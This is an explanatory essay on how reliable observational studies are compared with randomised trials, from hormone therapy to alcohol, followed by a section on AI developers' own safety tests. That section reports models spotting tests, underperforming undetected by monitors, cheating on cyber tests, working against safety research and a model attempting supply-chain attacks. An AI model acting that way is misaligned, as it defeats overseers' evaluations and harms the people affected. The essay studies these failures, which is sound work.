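Nobody is likely to run a large randomised trial of whether paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism, so the question will probably depend on observational data for a long time. Researchers did eventually run trials of some other treatments, in one case after millions of women had taken the drug for years. These cases show how wrong a well-supported observational finding can be, but not how often such findings are wrong.

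### Hormones and the heart before 2002

Hormone therapy replaces the oestrogen that the ovaries stop making at menopause. Women who still have a uterus usually take the oestrogen with a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining. The treatment relieves hot flushes and prevents bone loss. By the early 1990s many doctors also believed that it protected the heart.

Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which began following a large group of US nurses in 1976. *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease* covered 48,470 of them for up to ten years. Women taking oestrogen had 0.56 times the risk of major coronary disease (95% interval 0.40 to 0.80), after the researchers adjusted for age and other risk factors. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues extended the work to 59,337 women and to oestrogen taken with progestin in *Postmenopausal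 estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*. Women taking the combination had 0.39 times the risk (0.19 to 0.78), according to *Hormone replacement therapy & cardiovascular disease*. With four more years of data, this rose to 0.64, according to *Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*.

Other studies found similar results. A 1998 meta-analysis, cited in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, put the ratio at 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for the combination. Short trials had also shown that hormones improved women's cholesterol levels, which was a plausible mechanism. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

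The first serious warning came from HERS, a randomised trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. Hormones had no overall effect on their risk of heart problems and seemed to raise it in the first year. Some observational researchers then re-examined their own data and found the same early rise in women with heart disease but none in apparently healthy women, which led to speculation that only women who were already ill were at risk. Grady and Hulley, whose editorial Sadovsky summarised in *Tips from Other Journals*, still wanted more evidence from trials before doctors recommended hormones to prevent heart disease.

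### What the trial found

The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, few of whom had heart disease, to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. It was meant to run for 8.5 years. The investigators stopped it after an average of 5.2, when breast cancers had crossed a limit fixed in advance and the overall risks seemed to exceed the benefits. The Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, reported these results:

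| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Cases per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39 to 3.25) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.92) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) | 5 fewer |

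Deaths from all causes were about equal in the two groups, with a ratio of 0.98.

The observational studies were badly wrong about how hormones affect the heart, but they were right about some other effects. They had linked hormones to breast cancer, which is why the trial's planners chose it as the main harm to watch, and they had suggested that hormones protect against hip fractures.

In later counts, the trial's ratio for coronary disease fell from 1.29 to 1.24, and then to 1.18 (0.95 to 1.45) for the whole treatment period, which is compatible with no effect. So the trial is strong evidence against the 40% to 50% reduction that doctors had believed in, but much weaker evidence that the treatment causes heart disease.

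### Why the studies disagreed

Women who took hormones were healthier to begin with, so confounding was the obvious possible reason that observational and trial results disagreed. The Women's Health Initiative could examine this because it also followed women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* compared 53,054 of them with the women in the trial. After adjustment for age, the hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and clots in hormone users relative to non-users were 39% to 48% lower in the observational group. A bias of that size would turn a true ratio of 1.29 into one between 0.67 and 0.79.

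But part of the gap came from when follow-up began. *Point*, an article on whether studies should follow people from their first exposure, explains that the observational studies enrolled women already taking hormones. Most of them had passed the early period of higher risk, and women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones were less likely to be in the study.

Suppose a treatment raises the risk of a heart attack by 50% for two years and lowers it by 10% after that, and the underlying risk is constant. A trial that follows new users for five years will find a risk ratio of about 1.14, because two of the five years fall in the high-risk period. If only a tenth of the follow-up in an observational study falls in that period, the study will find a ratio of about 0.96. Both averages are correct, but only the trial's applies to a woman deciding whether to start the treatment.

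Age mattered as well. Women in the trial joined at an average age of 63. Nearly 80% of the nurses who used hormones had started within two years of menopause, when their arteries were probably in better condition.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' records as a sequence of target trials, each comparing women who had just started the combined treatment with women who had not. The ratio for heart disease was now 1.42 in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the disagreement with the trial. Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic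 Research*, likewise found that the two kinds of study agree on an early rise in heart disease and a later one in breast cancer.

This is a real achievement, but the reanalysis came six years after the trial, when everybody knew which answer to look for, and an interval from 0.92 to 2.20 is consistent with quite a few different answers. The reanalyses after HERS are a better guide to what researchers can do before they know the answer. They found no early rise in healthy women, but the Women's Health Initiative later did.

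The disagreement persisted in the wider literature. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled 26 trials and 47 observational studies published from 2000 to 2019. Both kinds of study showed more blood clots with the therapy, with ratios of 1.70 in the trials and 1.32 in the observational studies. But the observational studies still showed 21% fewer heart attacks, and the women in them were younger and healthier than those in the trials.

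### The dispute over the warning labels

After the trial, the FDA put boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on hormone products. In November 2025 it announced that the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia would be removed from these warnings. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining for oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body.

The FDA argued that the warnings had scared women away from a useful treatment by applying results from women in their sixties to women around fifty. The evidence on timing gives that argument decent support. The US health department went further and said that women who start within ten years of menopause may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by up to 50%, which is close to the claim that the trial had overturned. For these women, Hernán and colleagues found a reduction of 16% in their main analysis,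 with an interval that includes no effect. Adjusting for women who did not stick to their original choice gave a ratio of 0.54, but the interval ran from 0.19 to 1.51.

Critics also objected to the procedure, because the FDA had heard from a panel of experts it had invited, many of them known supporters of hormone therapy, instead of convening a formal advisory committee. Low-dose vaginal oestrogen caused less argument because very little of it reaches the bloodstream. Opponents feared that women would take hormones in pills or patches to prevent heart disease or dementia, a use that the US Preventive Services Task Force had recommended against in 2022.

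One contradiction about breast cancer is still unexplained. In a separate Women's Health Initiative trial, women without a uterus who took oestrogen alone had fewer breast cancers than those on placebo, but observational studies from around the world find more breast cancer among women who take oestrogen alone.

### Moderate drinking

For decades, studies found that people who drank a little alcohol lived longer than people who drank none. The graph of death rates against alcohol intake was shaped like a J, with rates falling slightly from non-drinkers to light drinkers and then climbing with heavier drinking.

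In the 1980s the British epidemiologist Gerry Shaper and his colleagues pointed out that many non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were ill. Suppose 70% of a study's non-drinkers have never drunk and 10% of them die during the study, while the other 30% are former drinkers and 16% of them die. The death rate for all non-drinkers is then 11.8%. If 10% of light drinkers die, the same as among people who never drank, their death rate is 0.85 times that of all non-drinkers, and alcohol seems to prevent about one death in seven.

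Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Moderate" Drinkers Have Reduced Mortality Risk?*, found that light drinkers across 87 studies had 0.86 times the death rate of non-drinkers. After they corrected for former drinkers in the comparison group and for other study features, the ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval that included 1. In 2023 the same group repeated the analysis with 107 studies and got 0.93, again not clearly different from 1.

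The presence of former drinkers among the abstainers may not fully explain why moderate drinkers have lower mortality. In December 2024 a committee of the US National Academies looked only at studies that compared moderate drinkers with people who had never drunk. It found 16% lower mortality among the drinkers, an association in which it had moderate certainty, and about 10% more breast cancer. The lower mortality doesn't prove that alcohol helps, because in many countries lifelong abstainers are poorer than moderate drinkers or have been in bad health since they were young, and surveys measure such differences badly.

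Genetic variants can help separate the effects of alcohol from those of income and health. Many people in East Asia inherit a variant that makes alcohol unpleasant, so they drink less for a reason largely unrelated to either. Millwood, Walters and colleagues (2019), in *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology*, used two such variants in a study of about 500,000 Chinese adults. Men who reported drinking moderately had the fewest strokes. But when the researchers used genes to predict how much men drank, strokes increased with alcohol intake and moderate drinking no longer appeared protective. The women, who carried the same variants but hardly drank, served as a negative control, and among them the variants made no difference to stroke. The genetic results showed no clear effect on heart attacks in either direction, so a small benefit to the heart remains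 possible.

A long randomised trial might settle whether moderate drinking is good for health, and the US National Institutes of Health started one. It shut the trial down in 2018, after an inquiry found that staff had sought most of the funding from the alcohol industry. Critics had also pointed out that the trial was long enough to detect a benefit to the heart but probably too short to detect cancers, which favoured the sponsors.

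Official advice has moved away from the idea that a little alcohol is good for people, but it still varies by source. The World Health Organization said in 2023 that no level of drinking is safe. The US dietary guidelines of January 2026 dropped the limits of two drinks a day for men and one for women, and just advise people to drink less. British guidelines advise no more than 14 units a week, about six pints of beer.

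### Beta-carotene

People who eat more beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, get less lung cancer. In the 1980s this seemed a good reason to test it as a pill. In a Finnish trial of 29,133 male smokers, published in 1994, those given beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer than the rest. In an American trial of smokers and asbestos workers, those given beta-carotene and vitamin A together had 28% more, and the trial ended early.

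People who eat a lot of fruit and vegetables tend to smoke less, and these foods contain many substances besides beta-carotene. The pills also contained far more beta-carotene than a normal diet. So the observation about food may have been sound, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence that a high-dose pill would be safe for smokers.

### How typical are such reversals?

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, took 45 highly cited studies that had claimed a treatment worked and looked for larger or better-controlled studies of the same question. Later research had contradicted 7, found weaker effects for another 7 and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly tested the remaining 11. Five of the six non-randomised studies had been contradicted or had overstated the effect, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. However, six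 studies is a very small sample, and one of them was the Nurses' Health Study finding on hormones.

*Deming, data and observational studies* (Young and Karr, 2011) listed 52 claims from observational research that 12 randomised trials later tested. The trials confirmed none of them, and for five they found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Young and Karr blamed researchers who test many associations and publish the ones that look striking. But they described their search for claims as informal. Many of the claims concerned vitamins, and because only 12 trials tested all 52, the failures were not independent of one another.

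Both papers started from claims that something worked. Other researchers have collected every pair of results they could find on a set of topics, whether or not the results had attracted attention, and their findings are quite different.

Bröckelmann, Balduzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomized controlled trials*, took 129 questions from systematic reviews in leading medical journals, each studied in both trials and cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. For the 120 questions with yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, they divided the trials' risk ratio by the cohort studies' ratio. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and the average was 1.04 (0.97 to 1.11).

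Agreement was just as close in nutrition. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, matched single trials with single cohort studies and found that the ratio between their results averaged 1.00 across 54 pairs. But they had left out comparisons between a supplement and the same nutrient in food, the mismatch that caused the trouble with beta-carotene. Their result shows that trials and cohort studies can agree on diet when they address nearly the same question.

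A further analysis by Bröckelmann and colleagues partly explains why Young and Karr saw so many failures. The trials' ratios were on average 18% higher, meaning less benefit, where cohort studies had suggested a benefit, and 19% lower where cohort studies had suggested harm or no effect. These errors cancelled out in the overall average, but anyone who looks only at promising findings will see mostly disappointing trial results.

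Some of that pattern would appear even without bias. Selecting cohort results below 1 favors those that are low partly by chance, so a second study will tend to come out higher.

### How average agreement hides large errors

A few of the single cases behind the average of 1.04 show how much it conceals.

| Treatment and outcome | Trials | Cohort studies | Trials divided by cohort studies |
|---|---|---|---|
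| Surgery for a torn Achilles tendon: second tear | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Clopidogrel, a blood thinner: major bleeding | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| Vitamin D: death | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| DPP-4 inhibitors, for diabetes: hospital stay for heart failure | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.33 |
| Digoxin, a heart drug: death | 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| Blood transfusion: death | 0.94 | 2.49 | 0.38 |

Doctors give digoxin and transfusions to sicker patients, so both appear to increase deaths in cohort studies. Vitamin D appears to prevent them, probably because healthy people spend more time outdoors and have more of it in their blood. The average for vitamin D and digoxin alone would be about 0.93, which looks like decent agreement even though both cohort results were badly wrong.

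The diabetes drugs are the most worrying case for anyone judging a safety claim. The trials suggested that these drugs increased hospital admissions for heart failure, while the cohort studies suggested that they reduced admissions.

Analysts describe this scatter with a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new comparison of the same kind should fall. It runs from 0.63 to 1.71 for Bröckelmann and colleagues and from 0.64 to 1.56 for Stadelmaier and colleagues. The confidence interval around the average is much narrower because it reflects only uncertainty about the average. It shrinks as researchers add more pairs, whereas the prediction interval stays wide as long as the pairs really differ from each other. If the differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, more than a third of the comparisons in Bröckelmann's collection are off by a factor of at least 1.25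 in either direction.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions the trials and cohort studies asked, rather than bias in the cohort studies. The prediction interval was 0.45 to 2.21 when the questions were only broadly similar and 0.73 to 1.54 when they matched more closely. It was also narrower for surgery and other invasive procedures (0.79 to 1.26) than for drugs (0.48 to 2.24).

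Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between observational and trial results in 80% of drug comparisons, but their other figures are much less reassuring. They divided each observational result by the matching trial result. Across 74 pairs, the median ratio was 0.92, but the ratios ranged from 0.09 to 6.50, and 43% were below 0.70 or above 1.43. In 13 pairs, the two results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

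The two most extreme ratios could be due to chance, because the trials behind them were small and imprecise. The 0.09 comes from a comparison of two arthritis drugs in which the only trial had an interval from 0.78 to 48.71. The 6.50 comes from trials of blood thinners whose pooled interval ran from 0.01 to 1.3. But imprecision also raises the 80% figure, since two imprecise results rarely differ significantly. *Systematic differences in effect estimates between observational studies and randomized control trials* (Kimachi, Onishi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the amount of agreement depends heavily on how it is defined. In 56 reviews on kidney disease, the average ratio was 1.05, and only eight reviews had a significant gap between the two kinds of study. Yet in 27 of the 56, one kind found a significant effect and the other did not.

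### Are harms different?

There is reason to expect observational studies to do better on side effects than on benefits. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug causes a certain harm can't take it into account when choosing who gets the drug, so there is less confounding. Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, describe this argument and compare pooled estimates of adverse effects from trials and observational studies in 58 pairs. The average ratio of the trial estimate to the observational estimate was 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15), and the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlapped in 54 pairs.

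Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of agreement when harms are rare and the intervals are wide. In 23 of the pairs, neither kind of study had found a significant difference, so their agreement may mean only that both were too small. Bröckelmann and colleagues' 20 pairs on drug safety also had an average close to 1 (1.06), but the prediction interval ran from 0.60 to 1.90. That is no narrower than for their other outcomes, so it gives little support to the hope that harms are easier to estimate from observational data.

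Golder and colleagues found one direct contradiction, in which trials showed more breast cancer with hormone therapy and observational studies showed less. The comparison came from *Menopausal hormone therapy after breast cancer*, which concerns women who had already had the disease. Their doctors knew about the possible harm and presumably gave hormones to the women they thought least likely to relapse. The paper calls the observational studies "essentially uninformative" on safety. The argument about unexpected harms therefore doesn't apply once people expect the harm, as they usually do by the time someone makes a safety claim about it.

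### Warnings after approval

Randomised trials also leave many safety problems undiscovered. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA later added a boxed warning or issued a safety communication about a new risk, or the manufacturer withdrew the drug for safety reasons. The first such event typically came about four years after approval.

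Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so the 32% is not the share that were unsafe. Rofecoxib, which the FDA approved in 1999, is not in the sample. Most of the drugs were still worth taking for the right patients, who now had better information about them.

Warnings can be wrong as well. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric problems on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, mainly because of reports from users. It removed the warning in 2016, after a randomised trial with about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in such problems. In the meantime the warning may well have deterred some smokers from taking the drug.

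### Do revisions count for or against a method?

The research on hormones is enough to make a good case for distrusting observational studies. The studies were large, had followed women for up to 20 years, and had similar results. But they shared the same flaws, and agreement between studies with a common flaw adds little evidence. The error came to light only because somebody paid for a trial with 16,608 women. Without that trial, doctors might still be prescribing hormones to protect the heart, and the published evidence for doing so would have looked stronger every year.

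Observational research also has a good defence. Observational researchers had raised the alarm about breast cancer before the trial began. After the trial, they worked out what had gone wrong and changed their methods. They now normally follow people from the day they start a treatment, and the close prediction for the SOUL diabetes trial came from that kind of study. A low number of revisions also doesn't show that a method is reliable, because it may only mean that nobody checks the findings.

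I think the defence is right about the field, since medicine knows more about hormones than it did in 1991, but the sceptic is right about the single study. A woman who started taking hormones in 1991 to protect her heart had to rely on that year's evidence. She could not have known from the published papers that the finding about heart protection would be overturned while the one about hip fractures would hold up.

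The famous reversals are a selected sample. Hormone therapy is well known because the observational findings were overturned, while the agreement between observational studies and trials on Achilles tendons gets little attention. Systematic comparisons of the two methods are less selective, but they can include only questions that have been tested in trials. Researchers don't run trials when the answer seems obvious or the experiment would be unethical, so these comparisons leave out the link between smoking and lung cancer, perhaps the greatest success of observational research.

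### Fields with few later checks

Suppose that in each of two fields, 35 of every 100 safety claims are wrong. In the first field, later research catches 90% of the errors, so about 32 claims are revised. In the second, it catches 10%, so only three or four are revised. Both fields have the same number of wrong claims, but the second looks far more trustworthy because most of its errors have not been caught and are still in circulation.

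AI is currently much closer to nutrition than to medicine. A drug may stay on the market for decades, which gives regulators time to find a harm that takes four years to surface. Developers often replace an AI model within a year. By the time a slow harm appeared, few people might still be using the model that caused it, and no one would ever record that the original safety claim was wrong.

A claim that nobody has revised deserves extra trust only if somebody had a fair chance of proving it wrong. That lesson from medicine applies to AI, but the prediction intervals can't be applied directly because they describe drugs, diets and operations. For some claims about AI, providing that chance would take little effort. Checking the claim about hormones and the heart took more than five years and involved 16,608 women, whereas an outside team with access to a model can often rerun a developer's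 test in days.

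## Safety tests that AI developers run on their own models

If an outside team reruns a developer's test and gets the same score, it confirms the score but not the safety claim based on it. That claim also depends on what the developer chose to test, how hard it tried to make the model succeed, and which scores it counted as safe. Developers explain these choices, if at all, in a system card, the report in which they describe a new model's tests and draw conclusions about its safety.

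### From a feared harm to a claim

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The developer can't let anyone try this, so it tests the model on a safer substitute task. It chooses the task, how to get the model to attempt it, the threshold to compare the score with, and what to conclude from the result.

| Step | Example | The developer's choices |
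|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | An untrained person makes a virus with the model's help | Which harms to test for, and whose abilities to worry about |
| Stand-in task | Questions about why a laboratory procedure failed | The format, the difficulty and who writes the questions |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and training that bring out the most the model can do | How much time and skill to spend, and how many attempts to allow |
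| Threshold | The average score of human experts | Where to set it, and whether to announce it before the test |
| Conclusion | "The model does not meaningfully help untrained people" | Which tests to rely on when they disagree |

The format of the questions alone can hide a difference between two models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on laboratory problems in virology. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Anyone who read only OpenAI's system card for o3 would have thought that it was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI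 could not have known what SecureBio would recommend, because SecureBio published its method after the card came out.

The comparison a developer chooses matters too. Google DeepMind compared its Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and the new model did somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On the virology test, the experts had answered the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

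A model that beats experts on biology questions isn't necessarily dangerous. It may correctly explain why a cell culture died and still be unable to teach a beginner to grow one. A developer can therefore have good reasons to call a high-scoring model safe, but it needs to give them. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers usually don't. For example, OpenAI said its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been too high.

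A test adds nothing to a safety claim if the developer would call its model safe at any score. Developers can prevent this by setting a threshold in advance and keeping to it. Stein-Perlman gives an example in which Anthropic seemed to relax its standard. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one of its biology tests was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. In its system card for the next generation, Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold on that test and did not mention its earlier doubts.

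### Why a poor attempt looks like safety

A developer that wants to advertise its model's coding skills has a strong incentive to get the model's best performance. But on a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring, so leaving out a useful tool or letting the model give up early makes the model look safer, much as a drug looks safer in a trial too small to detect its side effects.

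Weak elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to draw out what a model can do, can greatly lower its test scores. Meta ran hacking tests on one of its models and concluded that they ruled out dangerous capabilities. According to Stein-Perlman, other researchers then repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests didn't justify it.

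On some of METR's tests of AI research skill, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran them and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 when Anthropic ran them, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between models. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples because developers publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show how large the error can be but don't establish its usual size.

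Counting only one attempt can also understate what a model can do. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and an attacker can usually try again. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Counting several attempts is fair only if the user can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, but someone following bad laboratory advice may not find out for weeks.

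Elicitation also determines how strongly a failed attempt suggests that a model is harmless. Suppose harmless models always fail a hacking test. If poor elicitation makes a dangerous model fail 60% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, in favor of the model being harmless. If better elicitation cuts that 60% to 5%, the ratio is 20. In both cases, a success would show that the model is dangerous, because harmless models always fail.

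Outside testers face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limit on the computing power a model may use in a test changes both the model's measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A test with last year's limit may therefore understate what this year's model can do for anyone willing to pay for more computing power.

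A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay partly defended the developers. The reader argued that current tests don't require long memory or learning on the job, so a model can match experts on them and still be of little use in practice. For that reason, the reader thought it reasonable to set a very high threshold and to worry less about elicitation, but agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning better. Stein-Perlman himself doubts that better tests would change many of the companies' decisions.

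### When a model recognises the test

Some tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Relying on these tests means assuming that the model behaves the same way in real use, but it may not if it can tell when it is being tested.

If a model recognises 80% of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but breaks the rules 5% of the time in the other 20%, the developer will record misbehaviour in 1% of tests (0.2 × 5%). In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate is 5%. More tests would not correct this bias. The error can occur without anyone intending it, because the model may have learned that certain kinds of situation call for caution.

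Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. A model that identifies the company it is attacking as simulated may infer that no harm will follow and attack more freely. A tester who doesn't know how the model would have acted had it believed the situation was real can't be sure whether the test overstates or understates the danger, or by how much.

The danger with capability tests is that a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model, when instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors, could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it does mean that when the monitors detect nothing, that is weak evidence that a low score is genuine. OpenAI also lists Astra's awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its tests of how well the model behaves.

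Other faults push capability scores up. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, meaning that it took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If the tester doesn't notice, the model gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown. A model may also have been trained on the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers had been in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such errors make a model look more dangerous than it is, so they matter less for a claim of safety than poor elicitation does.

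### What system cards leave out

Reed and colleagues checked how much outsiders can learn about these choices. They used a reporting standard called STREAM to assess how three system cards from spring 2025 reported chemical and biological tests. The cards were for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the card met each criterion. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

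Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three cards, and the other 16 were each met at least partly by one or more cards. None of the cards gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or specific conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. All three left out much of what a reader would need to judge how the developer got from the task to the claim. The most fully reported test in each card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

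The companies wrote these cards before STREAM existed. McCaslin helped create STREAM, so she had some interest in showing it was needed. The three cards were also among the most detailed available, which suggests that others disclosed less. But the comparison measures how well developers report their tests, and a developer may report an excellent test poorly.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Mahule assessed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Mahule rated 38.1% as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the worst ratings, with 26.3% well supported, 28.1% unsubstantiated and the remaining 45.6% in between.

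The claims behind these percentages came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University project that tests other people's models. The percentages therefore don't describe the system cards of the leading developers. A hobbyist's short model card could easily contain an unsupported safety claim.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that 2026 card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best results, because these depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use.

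The researchers also objected to how Anthropic presented bad news. In a test by AISI, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test it. It was also worse at resisting hidden malicious instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic published all of this, but under a headline they considered too reassuring. They found similar setbacks in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about how its models compare with others.

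The sevenfold figure is a ratio, so readers also need the underlying rates to judge how serious the change is. The complaint about the headline resembles the problem with drug trials whose conclusions are more favorable than their results. In both cases, readers can check the results instead of relying on the summary.

### Do outsiders get different results?

AI seems to have no equivalent of the Cochrane review on industry sponsorship. Nobody appears to have systematically compared developers' and outsiders' results on the same models and risks, so nobody can put a figure on the average bias of developers' own tests.

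*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and third parties report about the social impacts of AI models. It examines 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It checks them for seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could report reliably on matters such as costs and the sources of their training data.

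Part of the difference in rigour may come from how Reuel and colleagues selected their sources. They mostly limited third-party papers to peer-reviewed work but didn't require peer review for developers' reports. They also left out tests of catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. More importantly, they measured whether evaluators reported on a topic, so their study can't show whether developers' results are more favourable than third parties'.

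Outside evaluators do not always explain their work more fully than developers do. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 and scored how fully each described various aspects of the evaluation, on a scale of 0 to 2. Averaging their scores gives about 1.0 for the seven reports by outside bodies and 0.8 for the 13 by developers. All seven outside reports scored zero for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

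### Each company tests the other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests.

Anthropic's tests did not consistently favor its own models, unlike the antipsychotic trials, in which the sponsor's drug nearly always won. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested OpenAI's models for Anthropic and judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks.

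OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions that tested whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often but gave more false answers, so which company's models did better depends on how one weighs refusals against false answers.

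The tests still favoured one developer's models or the other's for reasons that had little to do with safety. Bowman and colleagues used software that Anthropic had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its tools in about 6% of all transcripts. These errors could make OpenAI's models look less capable, and also less dangerous, because a model that can't operate its tools can't do much damage with them. In a test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the software.

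OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions had the opposite flaw. Its testers developed the prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude. Claude did better, but it may have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for. A company can easily make a rival look good by reusing tests designed to find faults in its own models.

OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's findings matched its own earlier internal findings, which is modest evidence that its private tests work. But the conditions were unusually favourable to honesty. All the models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the results, and each company knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models. Both had agreed to take part and shared their findings before publication. None of these conditions apply when a developer tests its own model alone before a launch.

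### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in how well it stays within the limits of a task. Later that month, AISI published a test in which Astra exceeded the limits of its task far more often than Sol did. The detailed figures below for OpenAI's test come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and those for AISI's test come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

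| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
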